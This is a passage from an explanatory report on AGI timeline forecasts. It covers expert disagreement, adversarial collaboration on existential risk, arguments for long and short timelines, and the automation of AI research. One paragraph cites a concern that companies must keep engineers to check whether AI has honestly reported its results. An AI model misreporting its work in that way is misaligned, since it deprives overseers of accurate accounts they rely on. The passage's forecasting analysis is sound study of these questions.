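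In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, debated and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

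The participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the worried group and the sceptics, or one percentage point out of 20, even if it had a clear answer by 2030. The two groups disagreed far less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about whether it would do so this century. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. This suggests that a large part of their dispute was about speed, although the thousand-year question also covered less extreme outcomes.

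These experiments dealt with risk, and debate might do more to narrow disagreements about AGI dates. For example, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. Nearly all of the change came from Lifland, who moved from 2060 to 2035, and much of it came before they published AI 2027 together. AI also improved rapidly in those years, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from argument and how much from new evidence.

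A group doesn't necessarily become more accurate when its forecasts converge. Organisers can check whether discussion improved accuracy by recording everyone's forecasts before and after it, then scoring both sets once the outcome is known. This works only for questions that resolve soon.

### Why informed people still disagree

Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether present methods can produce AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast AI could improve itself. The date a forecaster gives depends on their answers to these questions as well as on any trend they extrapolate.

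Researchers' answers about methods don't always fit their dates. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said present methods were enough. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 respondents must be in both the 52.4% and the 66%, and they either expect a breakthrough very soon or hadn't connected the two answers.

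#### The case for a long wait

Someone can expect AGI to take decades and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil is how much they think benchmarks reveal about whole jobs. There are good reasons to doubt that benchmarks reveal much. Test designers favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that software can check, and companies can train AI on similar tasks. Work that nobody knows how to score is harder to train for, so AI may improve at it more slowly.

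A simple formula shows why the remaining work matters so much. If AI does a share *a* of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and automating 80% makes it five times as fast. However good AI becomes at that 80%, the project can't go any faster until AI takes over some of the remaining 20%.

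Trust could be part of that remainder. Halstead suggests in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "epistemics and alignment" may delay the automated coder. A company can't dismiss its engineers if it needs them to check whether AI has reported its results honestly, even if the AI writes better code than they do. He notes that this problem has probably slowed past progress too, so the existing trend may already reflect some of that slowdown.

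Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect AI's full economic effects to come late, but a much weaker reason to expect HLMI to come late, because HLMI requires only that the technology be feasible, not widely used. Slow adoption could still delay HLMI indirectly if disappointing sales leave AI companies unable to pay for larger training runs.

#### The case for a short wait

People who expect AGI within a few years usually argue that AI only needs to automate AI research first, and could then help with whatever work remains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives several reasons why AI may automate AI research before most other work. Researchers do it mainly on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also understand their own work, have detailed records of it and would gain a large advantage over rivals by automating it.

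Research is already partly automated. The best AI systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's models of 2025. It also reports that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Greater use shows that OpenAI's staff find the AI valuable, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

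The formula for the remaining work helps this side of the argument as well. Going from 80% automation to 95% makes research 20 times as fast instead of five times, so progress could seem modest for years and then accelerate sharply. Computing power may prevent that, because experiments still take time to run however quickly AI designs them. AI also has surprising gaps. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

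Forecasters disagree about this mechanism as much as they do about AGI. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Nine months later, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress. AI researchers in general were far more doubtful in 2023, when, according to 80,000 Hours, their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043.

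Those low numbers are hard to reconcile with the same survey's HLMI forecast, in which respondents put the chance at about 25% by the early 2030s, because a machine that can do every task can do every task in AI research. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing a median with an average of curves, and some of it probably has the same cause as the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Whatever the cause, the survey is weak evidence against the short-wait argument, because its respondents gave HLMI a much higher chance than the automation of AI research, which should come first.

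Field and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed agreed about the next steps. They expected AI to become better at coding and mathematics, and to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI. Their predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.
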